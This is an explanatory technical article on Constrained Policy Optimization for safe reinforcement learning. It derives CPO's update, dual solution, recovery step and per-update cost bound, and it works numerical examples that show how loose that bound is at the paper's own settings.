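# Constrained Policy Optimization and its safety guarantee in large state and action spaces

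## What problem do CPO and similar methods solve?

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single score, while CPO also tries to keep one or more separate costs, such as damage or time spent in dangerous places, below limits that a designer sets in advance. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee that every policy during training, not only the final one, comes close to respecting the limits. The paper's motivating example is a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a new product, where a bad experiment can wreck the arm or hurt someone.

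A simpler robot illustrates the definitions. It comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to test methods like CPO. The robot moves on a flat floor, with one actuator for turning and another for driving. It must reach a goal circle, and each time it does, a new goal appears elsewhere. The floor also has hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through but should avoid. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and the layout changes each episode. Each step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1, and the limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode. Spending 25 steps in one hazard therefore counts the same as spending one step in each of 25 hazards.

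### From rewards to constraints

The *state* s is the robot's situation at one time step, including its velocity and the positions of the goal and the hazards. The robot's program receives an *observation* of it, a list of sensor readings. An *action* a is the pair of numbers it sends to the actuators. A *policy* π is the rule that connects the two, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. After each action the simulator returns a *reward* R, here a bonus for moving towards the goal and another for reaching it. The score of a policy is its expected return:

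J(π) = E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which reduces a reward 200 steps ahead to about 37% of its undiscounted value. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is 200 steps here and roughly measures how far ahead rewards still count substantially toward the score.

The *value* V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s onwards under the current policy. Q(s,a) is the same expectation when the first action is a, and the *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is used to compare actions within an episode. Costs have their own values and advantages. Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, and the current policy will incur 4 more units of cost on average from here. If driving straight on leads to 10 units and steering round leads to 1, the cost advantages of the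 two actions are +6 and −3. Driving straight on probably has the higher reward advantage too, because it is quicker, so the robot has to trade reward against cost.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ to this set-up, each with a limit dᵢ. The expected cost J_Cᵢ(π) has the same form as J(π), with cost in place of reward. A policy is *feasible* if J_Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest J(π). The framework predates deep learning. Its standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, for which the publisher, Routledge, lists network engineering objectives: shorter delays, fewer losses and higher throughput.

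A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for cost from the reward, but Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can tell beforehand which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. Achiam and colleagues found that the choice of penalty mattered a lot when they trained a four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip. The robot ran up massive costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. A limit lets the designer directly specify how much cost is acceptable.

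One discrepancy between theory and practice is how costs are summed. Achiam and colleagues discount costs in their theory, whereas Ray and colleagues add them up undiscounted. With γ = 0.995, 25 unsafe steps have a discounted cost of about 24 if they open the episode, about 5 if they are spread evenly over it, and about 0.2 if they close it. A limit of 25 on the discounted sum is therefore a different constraint from a limit of 25 on the undiscounted sum.

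### What an average limit permits

The constraint applies to the expected cost, so single episodes may exceed the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well under the limit of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. A robot could even spend every step of one episode in forty inside a hazard and still meet the constraint, with an average cost of exactly 25.

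Trained policies behave somewhat like this. Tetteh and Fleming ran CPO's final policies on a version of the hazard task with the same limit of 25, over 100 episodes for each of three training runs. The average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, so the other nine tenths averaged less than 6. With only three runs, the exact figures could easily shift, but rounding can't explain the gap between 19 and 139.

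Other formulations rule such episodes out more directly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes CPO's type of constraint alongside several stricter ones. A chance constraint caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. An almost-sure constraint requires, with probability 1, that the total cost of an episode stay within the limit, and an instantaneous version applies the same requirement to the cost of each step. *SteinGate* (2026) instead limits the expected value of a function of the episode's total cost, and a designer can choose that function to focus on the worst episodes.

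A small enough limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can still serve as a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds that expected number. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a robot collects apples among bombs for 15 steps, with a limit of 0.1 bombs. Discounting has little effect over so few steps, so a feasible policy touches a bomb in at most about 11% of episodes. For the robot with a limit of 25, the same inequality is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

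### Safety during training and safety at the end

Learning produces a sequence of policies, each of which acts in the world to gather data for the next. Ray and colleagues trained their simplest robots for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, so a training run passed through roughly 333 policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes *safe exploration*, which requires the constraints to hold throughout training, from *safe convergence*, which requires only the final policy to satisfy them. Safe convergence is enough for a robot that trains in simulation and goes to work afterwards, but a robot arm that learns on the factory floor needs safe exploration.

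CPO's *per-update guarantee* bounds the expected cost of every policy produced during training, which is harder than bounding the cost of the final policy alone. Achiam and colleagues contrast this with Lagrangian methods, which subtract a cost penalty from the reward and adjust its weight as training proceeds. The theory for those methods covers only the policy at convergence, and earlier policies may exceed the cost limit by any amount.

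Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. For 1,000-step episodes with a cost limit of 25, a rate of 0.025 or less means that the average training episode kept to the limit. They acknowledge that this measure can hide oscillation. A run that alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as a run that stays at 25, though half of its policies violate the limit. They also point out that standard methods which learn without a model or a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. CPO is such a method, since it gathers fresh episodes for each update. Even a perfect per-update guarantee would therefore leave some cost during training, and it would apply only to average cost.

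### Why small problems have exact solutions

CPO and similar methods are unnecessary when the states and actions are few enough to list and the transition probabilities are known. For example, suppose a robot chooses once per episode between a short route through a hazard, which has a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, and a detour, which has a reward of 4 and no cost. If the robot takes the short route with probability x, its expected reward is 4 + 6x and its expected cost is 50x. A limit of 25 on expected cost allows x up to 0.5, so the best policy takes each route with equal probability and earns 7 on average. A robot that always takes the same route can earn only 4 within the limit. An optimal policy in a CMDP may therefore have to be random. In this example, half of the episodes are expected to have a cost of 50, twice the limit.

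The general method works in the same way, with one unknown for each pair of state and action. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out. The unknown x(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the robot spends in state s taking action a, known as the *occupancy measure*. Expected reward is then a weighted sum of these shares, namely Σ x(s,a) R(s,a) divided by (1−γ), and expected cost is a weighted sum of the same form. One more set of equations keeps the shares physically possible:

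Σₐ x(s,a) = (1−γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s|s′,a′) is the probability of moving there from state s′ after action a′. The equation balances the time spent in a state against the ways of entering it. The problem is now linear, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the true optimum. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a in state s. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this change of variables turns a problem that is nonconvex in a policy's parameters into one that is linear in occupancies, where a cost limit adds just one inequality.

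The method has two requirements that a robot among hazards does not meet. The solver needs the transition probabilities, as *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) states, and a learning robot does not have them. It also needs a list of all the states, and their number typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as de Farias and Van Roy explain in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Linear Programming*. The simplest robot in the CPO experiments has 9 state variables and 2 action variables. Dividing each variable into ten levels gives a billion states and a hundred actions, and therefore a hundred billion unknowns. The humanoid robot in the same experiments, with 102 state variables and 10 action variables, would need 10¹¹² unknowns.

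De Farias and Van Roy shrank the unconstrained version of the problem by writing the value function as a weighted sum of a few functions chosen by hand. For a network of eight queues, they needed only 47 unknowns and a sample of 5,000 states, and their policy beat the best simple rule by more than 10%. But their method requires a good choice of functions, and the solver still needs the transition probabilities. CPO requires neither hand-chosen functions nor transition probabilities. It searches among the policies that a given neural network can express and learns from sampled episodes.

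### What "large" can mean

A problem that is too large for linear programming can be large in some respects but not others. The three robots that Achiam and colleagues trained to run in a circle differ in most of these respects. The parameter counts are based on the networks' layers of 64 and 32 units.

| Robot | State variables | Action variables | Policy parameters | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
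| Point mass | 9 | 2 | about 2,800 | 50–65 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 32 | 8 | about 4,500 | 500 |
| Humanoid | 102 | 10 | about 9,000 | 1,000 |

The number of states is infinite for all three, since positions and speeds vary continuously. A linear program cannot handle infinitely many states, but they alone are not a problem for CPO, which never lists states. The observation dimension is the number of readings the policy takes in, and it affects how much variety a batch of samples has to cover. The action dimension is the number of controls the policy sets at each step. The number of policy parameters determines the size of the space in which each update moves, and a researcher can increase it without changing the task. Ray and colleagues, for example, used two layers of 256 units, and the connections between those layers alone take 65,792 parameters.

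The horizon is separate from all of these. A point-mass task with two controls can have a very long horizon. The horizon enters CPO's guarantee explicitly, through the discount factor, but the number of states and the number of parameters do not appear in it. The table also shows that a failure on a humanoid is hard to diagnose because the humanoid has larger observation and action spaces, more parameters and longer episodes than the point mass.

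### Convex approximation and its neural alternatives

An optimisation problem is *convex* if any blend of two allowed solutions is also allowed and any solution that no small change can improve is optimal. The linear program over occupancies is convex, but the same task stated in the parameters of a neural network is not. For example, one network may steer left around a hazard and another right, both safely, while a network with the average of their parameters may drive straight into it.

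A *convex approximation* replaces such a problem with a convex one that resembles it near the current policy. At each update, CPO treats reward and cost as linear in the policy parameters and sets a quadratic limit on the step size, which approximates a limit on how much the action probabilities may change. The resulting subproblem is small and convex, so it can be solved efficiently. Its exact solution is the best step for the approximation, and how good that step is for the real robot depends on how closely the approximation matches the original problem.

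CPO updates its policy by solving a convex subproblem, but the policy is a neural network, and CPO uses further networks to estimate the values of reward and cost. A "neural-network-based alternative" to CPO trains the same kind of policy but enforces the cost limit without the convex subproblem. Lagrangian methods learn the weight of a penalty from observed violations. Other methods add a penalty term directly to the training loss, train a *safety critic* (a network that predicts future cost or failure from a state and an action), or learn a model of the environment to predict violations. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two Lagrangian methods, using policy networks of the same size for all three. CPO recomputed the weight on cost at every update, while the Lagrangian methods adjusted it gradually.

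## How does CPO compute one policy update?

CPO extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* for problems without cost limits. Both algorithms first run the current policy to collect a batch of episodes. They then estimate how small changes to the policy would affect its performance, pick the best change within a short distance of the current policy, and check it on the same batch before adopting it. CPO also applies a cost limit when picking and checking the change.

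### What CPO takes from TRPO

The episodes come from the old policy π, but the program needs to know how a new policy π′ would perform. An exact formula connects the two:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s,a) ] / (1−γ)

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, but the average is over states and actions that the new policy would encounter. Computing this average for every candidate policy would require running each one. TRPO therefore averages over the states that the old policy visited and changes only the action probabilities. The result is a *surrogate* for the true change in reward. Its value and gradient are correct at the old policy, but it becomes less accurate as the new policy visits different states. If a robot starts to pass hazards on the left instead of the right, the surrogate still gives most weight to states on the right.

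TRPO limits this error by restricting how much an update may change the action probabilities. It measures the change by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Schulman and colleagues first proved that reward can never fall if each update maximises the surrogate minus a penalty on the KL divergence. The penalty's weight is 4εγ/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest advantage. For γ = 0.99, the weight is 39,600ε, which allows only tiny steps. They therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence, averaged over the visited states, and called the set of policies within that limit the *trust region*.

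Their proof did not cover this replacement, so the evidence for it was experimental. Simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, with δ = 0.01 throughout. Robots trained with an older method that used a fixed penalty weight never learned to hop or walk forwards, even at the best of several step sizes.

The policies in these experiments and in CPO's are Gaussian. The network outputs a mean for each control, and the robot adds random noise with a learned standard deviation. Shifting one mean by Δ when the standard deviation is σ gives a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). A limit of 0.01 therefore allows an average shift of about 0.14 standard deviations in one control, or less in each if several controls change together.

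Achiam and colleagues kept the trust region and added a surrogate for cost. If A_C is the cost advantage and both averages use the old policy's states, the CPO update is:

maximise E[ A(s,a) ]
subject to J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s,a) ] / (1−γ) ≤ d
and average KL divergence ≤ δ

*Constrained Policy Optimization* also derives a stricter update, which adds to the cost a safety margin that grows with the KL divergence. This update would keep every policy feasible, but for discount factors near 1 the margin is so large that the steps might be very small. CPO leaves the margin out, so even an exact solution can exceed the cost limit, though by no more than a proved bound.

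### From episodes to a convex subproblem

The batches in the CPO experiments contained 50,000 or 100,000 time steps. For the apple-gathering point mass, with 15 steps per episode, that meant more than 3,000 episodes per update. For the humanoid it meant about 50. From each batch, the program estimates four quantities:

- The reward gradient g has one entry per policy parameter, which is the rate at which the surrogate reward rises as that parameter increases. The program multiplies each action's estimated advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and averages over the batch. A step along g makes actions with high advantages more probable.
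- The cost gradient b is the same calculation with cost advantages, scaled by 1/(1−γ).
- The slack c is the current policy's average cost minus the limit, J_C(π) − d. It is negative when the policy is under the limit.
- The matrix H describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to each combination of parameters. For a parameter change x, the KL divergence is approximately ½xᵀHx. There is no linear term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at x = 0.

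These quantities define the convex subproblem:

maximise g·x
subject to c + b·x ≤ 0
and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The allowed values of x form an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the cost limit may cut off part of it with a flat boundary. The solution is the point in the remaining region farthest in the direction of g.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.01, g = (3, 4), b = (0, 10) and c = −0.5. The trust region is then a circle of radius √0.02 ≈ 0.141. Increasing either parameter raises reward, but only the second affects cost, and the policy is currently 0.5 below its cost limit.

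Without the cost limit, the best step follows g to the edge of the circle, at (0.085, 0.113). It would raise reward by 0.71 and cost by 1.13, which is 0.63 more than the limit allows. The limit allows the second parameter to rise by at most 0.05. CPO's step raises it by that much and raises the first parameter as far as the circle allows, giving (0.132, 0.05) and a predicted reward gain of 0.60. Shortening the unconstrained step until it met the cost limit would give (0.038, 0.05) and a gain of only 0.31, because the step would keep its original direction.

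### Solving the subproblem through its dual

With thousands of parameters, the solution is no longer visible from a drawing. CPO finds it through the *dual* problem, which replaces the two limits with prices. These prices are called *multipliers*: λ is the price of KL divergence and ν the price of cost. For any fixed prices, the best step is

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

The price ν sets the direction, by subtracting some of the cost gradient from the reward gradient, and λ then sets the length. Substituting this step back leaves a function of the two prices alone:

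(q − 2νr + ν²s)/(2λ) − νc + λδ

where q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. For any prices that are not negative, the function is at least as large as the best reward gain within the limits. Its minimum equals that gain, provided that some step satisfies both limits with room to spare. CPO therefore has to find only two numbers, whether the policy has two parameters or nine thousand. Each further cost limit would add one more.

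When there is a single cost limit and it affects the solution, the prices have an exact formula:

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) )
ν = (λc + r) / s

In the example, q = 25, r = 40 and s = 100. This gives λ = √(9/0.0175), about 22.7, and ν = (40 − 11.3)/100, about 0.29. The step is (3, 4 − 2.87)/22.7, which is (0.132, 0.05) as before. Achiam and colleagues derive the formula for a trust region without the factor ½, so their version has δ in place of 2δ. The CPO code in OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses 2δ.

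The multipliers also measure how much reward would increase if each limit were loosened. Raising the cost limit slightly would add about 0.29 units of reward per unit of cost. Raising δ from 0.010 to 0.011 would add about 0.023 units of reward.

### When the policy is already over its limit

The slack c changes from one update to the next, and the type of step changes with it. For the same g, b, H and δ, the subproblem gives these results:

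| Slack c | Step | ν | Predicted change in reward | Predicted cost relative to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0.085, 0.113) | 0 | +0.71 | −0.87 |
| −0.5 | (0.132, 0.050) | 0.29 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 0 | (0.141, 0) | 0.40 | +0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.100, −0.100) | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −0.141) | no solution | −0.57 | +0.59 |

At c = −2, the policy is so far under its cost limit that no step in the trust region could reach the limit, so the constraint has no effect and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. At c = 1, the policy is over the limit but can return within one update, and CPO makes that update at a small loss of reward.

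At c = 2, even the most cost-reducing step in the trust region leaves the policy over the limit. The general condition for this is c > 0 and c²/s > 2δ, which here means an excess of more than about 1.41. The subproblem then has no solution, and CPO takes a *recovery step*:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

This step goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers cost fastest, regardless of the effect on reward. Achiam and colleagues justify this direction as the one that the ordinary CPO step approaches as the set of acceptable steps shrinks to a point. They specify the step only for problems with one cost limit.

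Recovery can take many updates. If the two-parameter policy were 10 units over its limit and the gradients stayed the same, CPO would need seven recovery steps before the subproblem had a solution again. Each step needs a new batch of episodes, so the robot would keep exceeding its cost limit throughout the recovery.

### Avoiding the inverse of H

All of these formulas contain H⁻¹, and H has one row and one column per policy parameter. H has about 81 million entries for the humanoid's policy of about 9,000 parameters, and more than 4 billion for the larger networks that Ray and colleagues used. Storing and inverting such a matrix at every update would be impractical.

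CPO needs only the two vectors H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, and like TRPO it approximates them by the *conjugate gradient method*. To find H⁻¹g, the method starts from a guess y = 0 and repeatedly improves it until Hy is close to g. Each iteration moves y in a new direction that preserves the progress made along earlier ones. The method requires only products of H with given vectors, not H itself, and a neural-network library can compute each product in about the time it takes to compute one gradient.

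Without rounding error, the method would reach the exact answer in at most as many iterations as there are parameters. Schulman and colleagues stopped after 10 and found that more iterations did not make the policy improve faster. They also computed the products on only a tenth of the data, which reduced the total computation to about that of one extra gradient.

Those tests had no cost limit. In CPO, the approximation also affects how the update handles the cost constraint. *KFCPO* (2025), which proposes a different approximation of H, lists the limited number of iterations as one source of error in CPO. Each iteration from a zero start can only increase the estimate of s, so stopping early leaves the estimate too small and the ratio c²/s too large. If the policy is over its limit, CPO may then take a recovery step even though the subproblem has a solution. If the policy is under its limit,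 CPO may treat the whole trust region as safe and drop the cost constraint when it should apply.

### Checking the step by line search

The proposed step is optimal for a linear model of reward and cost and a quadratic model of the KL divergence. Before adopting the step, CPO applies it to the network and recalculates the surrogates and the KL divergence on the batch without these approximations. If a check fails, CPO shortens the step and tries again. This *line search* also comes from TRPO, where Schulman and colleagues found that without it, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

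OmniSafe's code accepts a step only if it keeps the average KL divergence within δ and raises the surrogate cost by no more than the available slack. If the policy started under its cost limit, the step must also not lower the surrogate reward. After each failed attempt, the code multiplies the step by 0.8 and tries again, up to 20 attempts in total. The last attempt uses about 1.4% of the original step. If every attempt fails, the policy stays unchanged. For a policy already over the limit, the cost check requires only that the surrogate cost not rise, so an accepted step can still leave the policy infeasible.

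The line search needs no new episodes because it reuses the states and advantage estimates behind the proposed update. It corrects for the curvature that the linear model leaves out, but not for errors in those states and estimates.

The check also depends on consistent units. In OmniSafe's code, c is a cost per episode, while b and the cost check use the average cost advantage per time step. The file contains no factor of 1/(1−γ) to put them on the same scale. With γ = 0.995 that factor is 200, so unless the advantages are already rescaled, b in the two-parameter example would shrink from (0, 10) to (0, 0.05). Then c²/s would be 100, far above 2δ, so the code would treat the whole trust region as safe and propose the unconstrained step. The line search would measure a cost increase of about 0.006 instead of 1.13 and accept the step.

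### A safety margin from predicted failures

Achiam and colleagues expected these approximations to cause some violations, so they added a margin, which they call *cost shaping*. In place of the true cost C, the algorithm constrains a larger cost:

C⁺ = C + Δ

In the paper's experiments, C is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units makes this prediction and is retrained briefly at every update. The prediction covers the next 5 steps for the point mass on the circle task and the next 20 for the ant and the humanoid.

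Suppose a robot drives towards a hazard and the predicted probabilities of entering it over three steps are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. These add 1.8 to the shaped cost before the robot touches the hazard. The cost gradient therefore reflects the approach as well as the entry, which helps when unsafe states are rare.

Because Δ is never negative, any policy that keeps the shaped cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it, however poor the predictions are. The network's accuracy determines how useful the margin is. A network that always predicted 0 would add no margin, and one that always predicted 1 would add the same cost to every step and leave the robot little or no room to earn reward.

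On the two ant tasks, Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with and without cost shaping and measured the true cost. Shaping almost completely made up for the approximation errors, and CPO came close to satisfying the limit without shaping. Their main training curves plot the shaped cost for every task except the point mass's apple-gathering, which used no shaping. When a shaped-cost curve settles at the limit, the true cost is somewhat lower. These curves therefore show that CPO controls the cost it constrains, and part of the observed safety comes from the margin that shaping adds.

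### Recomputing the multiplier

CPO solves for ν from scratch at every update. A Lagrangian method keeps ν in memory and adjusts it according to the latest cost:

ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d))

The learning rate α determines how quickly the multiplier ν adjusts. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust region and line search, so both would propose the same step for the same ν. They tried α = 0.001 and α = 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which worked better.

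CPO adjusts to a sudden change in cost faster than the Lagrangian method does. Suppose the two-parameter policy has just been updated at c = −0.5 with ν = 0.29, and the next batch shows a cost 1 unit above the limit, with the same gradients. CPO recomputes ν as 0.70 and proposes a step that lowers cost by 1. The Lagrangian method, with α = 0.01, raises ν only to about 0.30. Its step increases cost by another 0.46, and later steps will keep increasing it until ν passes 0.40. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) describes the same weakness in stored multipliers, which cannot jump to the required value after a violation.

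When Achiam and colleagues trained the ant to run in a circle, the Lagrangian method roughly kept to the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because the multiplier didn't increase quickly enough. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could substantially reduce the reward.

Recomputing the multiplier also has a weakness, because each new value depends on a single batch. If the true slack in the example is −0.5 but an unusually safe batch gives an estimate of −1.2, CPO sets ν to 0 and takes the unconstrained step, which puts the policy 0.63 over its limit. The same error would change the Lagrangian multiplier by only 0.007. A stored multiplier averages out noise over many batches but responds slowly to real changes. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam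 (2021) presents the same CPO update but is more cautious about the comparison. He writes that the early experiments suggested an edge for CPO, but that the comparison is complicated and needs further analysis.

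## What does CPO's guarantee say, and what is it worth in numbers?

Even an exact solution of CPO's update can break the cost limit, and the per-update guarantee bounds the size of that violation. Achiam and colleagues state it as their Proposition 2:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)²

The new quantity, ε, is the largest absolute value of the expected cost advantage Ā(s) at any state. Ā(s) is the average of the old policy's cost advantages at state s over the actions that the new policy would choose. In TRPO's penalty, ε was the largest advantage of any single action. If the policy does not change, ε is zero, because a policy's own advantages average to zero at every state.

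### Deriving the bound

The proof starts from the exact formula behind TRPO's surrogate, applied to cost. The cost advantage of an action equals its immediate cost plus γV_C(s′) minus V_C(s), where s′ is the next state. Suppose the new policy runs for an episode and we add up the discounted advantages along the way. Each γV_C(s′) cancels against the V_C subtracted one step later, so only the episode's total cost minus V_C at the starting state remains. Averaged over episodes, this is the new policy's cost minus the old policy's cost:

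J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = Σ w′(s) Ā(s) / (1−γ)

The weight w′(s) is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state s. CPO's surrogate is the same sum with the old policy's shares w(s), so its error is

Σ (w′(s) − w(s)) Ā(s) / (1−γ)

Since |Ā(s)| is at most ε, the error is at most ε/(1−γ) times the total shift, Σ|w′(s) − w(s)|. This step treats every state as if it were the worst one. Achiam and colleagues suggest that other ways of bounding the sum could give useful new results.

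The second step bounds the shift itself. The *total variation* TV(s) between two policies at a state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. It is also the smallest probability with which two robots, one following each policy, must choose different actions there. After one different choice, the robots may never visit the same states again, so a single difference can affect the whole remaining horizon. Achiam and colleagues prove that

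Σ |w′(s) − w(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · E[TV(s)]

with the average taken over the old policy's states. Their proof writes the shift as γ(I − γP′)⁻¹(P′ − P)w, where P and P′ contain the transition probabilities between states under the two policies. The inverse can enlarge a vector by a factor of at most 1/(1−γ), and the entries of (P′ − P)w add up to at most 2E[TV(s)] in absolute value.

CPO limits KL divergence instead of total variation, so the third step converts one into the other. *Pinsker's inequality* states that TV ≤ √(KL/2). An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so an average KL divergence of at most δ means an average total variation of at most √(δ/2). Multiplying the three factors gives

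ε/(1−γ) × 2γ/(1−γ) × √(δ/2) = √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)²

CPO's update keeps the old cost plus the surrogate change at or below d. Adding the largest possible error to d gives the bound in Proposition 2. By the same argument, an update can lower the reward by at most that error, calculated with reward advantages instead of cost advantages.

Schulman and colleagues had already proved a similar bound for reward, but theirs used the largest divergence at any state. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their bound with the square of that largest divergence. CPO's bound uses the average divergence instead. It is closer to what TRPO and CPO actually do, because an algorithm can estimate an average from sampled states but cannot check every state. CPO's bound still contains one worst-case quantity, ε, which is a maximum over all states.

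### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every expectation is known exactly and that the original update problem is solved exactly. In practice, CPO estimates the expectations from samples and solves a linear and quadratic approximation of the problem, and the bound does not cover the resulting errors. The proof as written also assumes finitely many states and actions, though Achiam and colleagues intend the result for larger problems.

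Proposition 2 also applies only if the update problem has a solution. It allows a policy to exceed its limit by so much that CPO has to take recovery steps, which the proposition does not cover.

The bound suits learning with neural networks because it holds for any class of policies that contains the current one, and because violations do not accumulate as long as each update's optimization problem has a solution. Each update starts from the current policy's true cost, so the allowed excess over the cost limit does not grow with the number of updates.

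### The bound at the paper's own settings

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. With these values, √(2δ) is 0.141 and 1/(1−γ)² is 40,000, so the allowed excess is about 5,600ε. The cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. A cost of 1 per unsafe step can add up to at most 200 after discounting, even if the robot never leaves the unsafe area. Once ε exceeds about 0.036, the allowed excess is larger than this maximum, so Proposition 2 puts no useful bound on such a cost.

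An ordinary update easily exceeds that value. In the earlier example of a robot with a hazard between it and its goal, driving straight on has a cost advantage of +6 and steering round the hazard has −3. These advantages average to zero if the old policy drives straight on with probability 1/3. Raising that probability to 0.40 produces a KL divergence of 0.0097 at this state, just inside the limit. The expected cost advantage becomes 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6, so ε is at least 0.6 and the allowed excess is at least 3,400.

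At these settings, the trust region does not tighten the bound. The shares of time in w and w′ each add up to 1, so the total shift between them cannot exceed 2, while the second step of the proof, with an average total variation of 0.071, gives an upper limit of 28. Replacing 28 with 2 reduces the allowed excess to 2ε/(1−γ), or 400ε. This smaller bound holds for any new policy that satisfies the surrogate cost constraint, however large its KL divergence. The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.01.

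| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Excess under Proposition 2 | Excess with no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 13ε | 20ε |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400ε | 200ε |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,600ε | 400ε |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000ε | 2,000ε |

The KL limit improves the bound only for effective horizons below about 15 steps. With an average total variation of 0.071, the old and new policies can differ in about one action in 14, so over a longer horizon the proof has to allow for them reaching completely different states.

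A smaller trust region would make the guarantee meaningful, but training would need far more data. To cap the excess at 1 when ε = 1, δ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A Gaussian policy with one control could then shift by an average of 0.000025 standard deviations per update, compared with 0.14 at δ = 0.01. Covering the same distance would take about 5,600 updates instead of one, or 280 million time steps at 50,000 per batch.

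This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it keeps ε fixed, and ε usually shrinks with the update. If ε were 1 at δ = 0.01 and fell in proportion to the step size, a δ of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ would be enough, with steps 75 times smaller than CPO's. The average KL limit can't ensure that ε falls this way, because it barely restricts changes at rarely visited states.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about TRPO. An update that maximises the provable bound on reward must keep the total variation at every state within (1−γ)/(8γ). For γ = 0.995 this limit is about 0.0006, and for γ = 1 it is zero, so the policy could not change at all.

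### A violation with perfect data

Real violations may be small or absent even if the bound is loose. But a small example shows that they can happen even when CPO knows every probability exactly.

Suppose a robot moves along a ledge with ten markers. At each marker, it either continues or turns back, which ends the episode safely. If it continues past all ten, it falls and incurs a cost of 1,024. Under the old policy, the robot continues with probability 0.5 at each marker, so it falls in one episode out of 1,024 on average, and the expected cost is 1.0. The cost limit is 2.5. This example omits discounting.

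The robot earns a reward of 1 for passing each of the first nine markers and 2 for passing the tenth. With these rewards, continuing has the same reward advantage at every marker, and the exact solution of CPO's update raises the probability of continuing to about 0.57 at each one. The KL divergence at each marker is just under 0.01.

The surrogate predicts the new policy's cost by adding a contribution from each marker to the old policy's cost. At the first marker, the old policy's expected cost is 1. It rises to 2 if the robot continues and falls to 0 if it turns back, so the cost advantages are +1 and −1. Their average under the new policy is 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14. At the second marker, the advantages are twice as large, but the old policy gets there half as often, so the contribution is again 0.14. All ten markers contribute the same amount, so the predicted cost is 1 + 10 × 0.14 = 2.4.

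The true cost is 1,024 × 0.57¹⁰, or about 3.7. The surrogate underestimates it because it uses the old policy's chances of reaching each marker. The old policy reaches the tenth marker in one episode out of 512, while the new one reaches it in one out of 157. CPO would accept the update as safe and exceed the limit of 2.5 by almost half. The higher cost would show up only in the next batch of episodes, which the robot would collect by running the unsafe policy.

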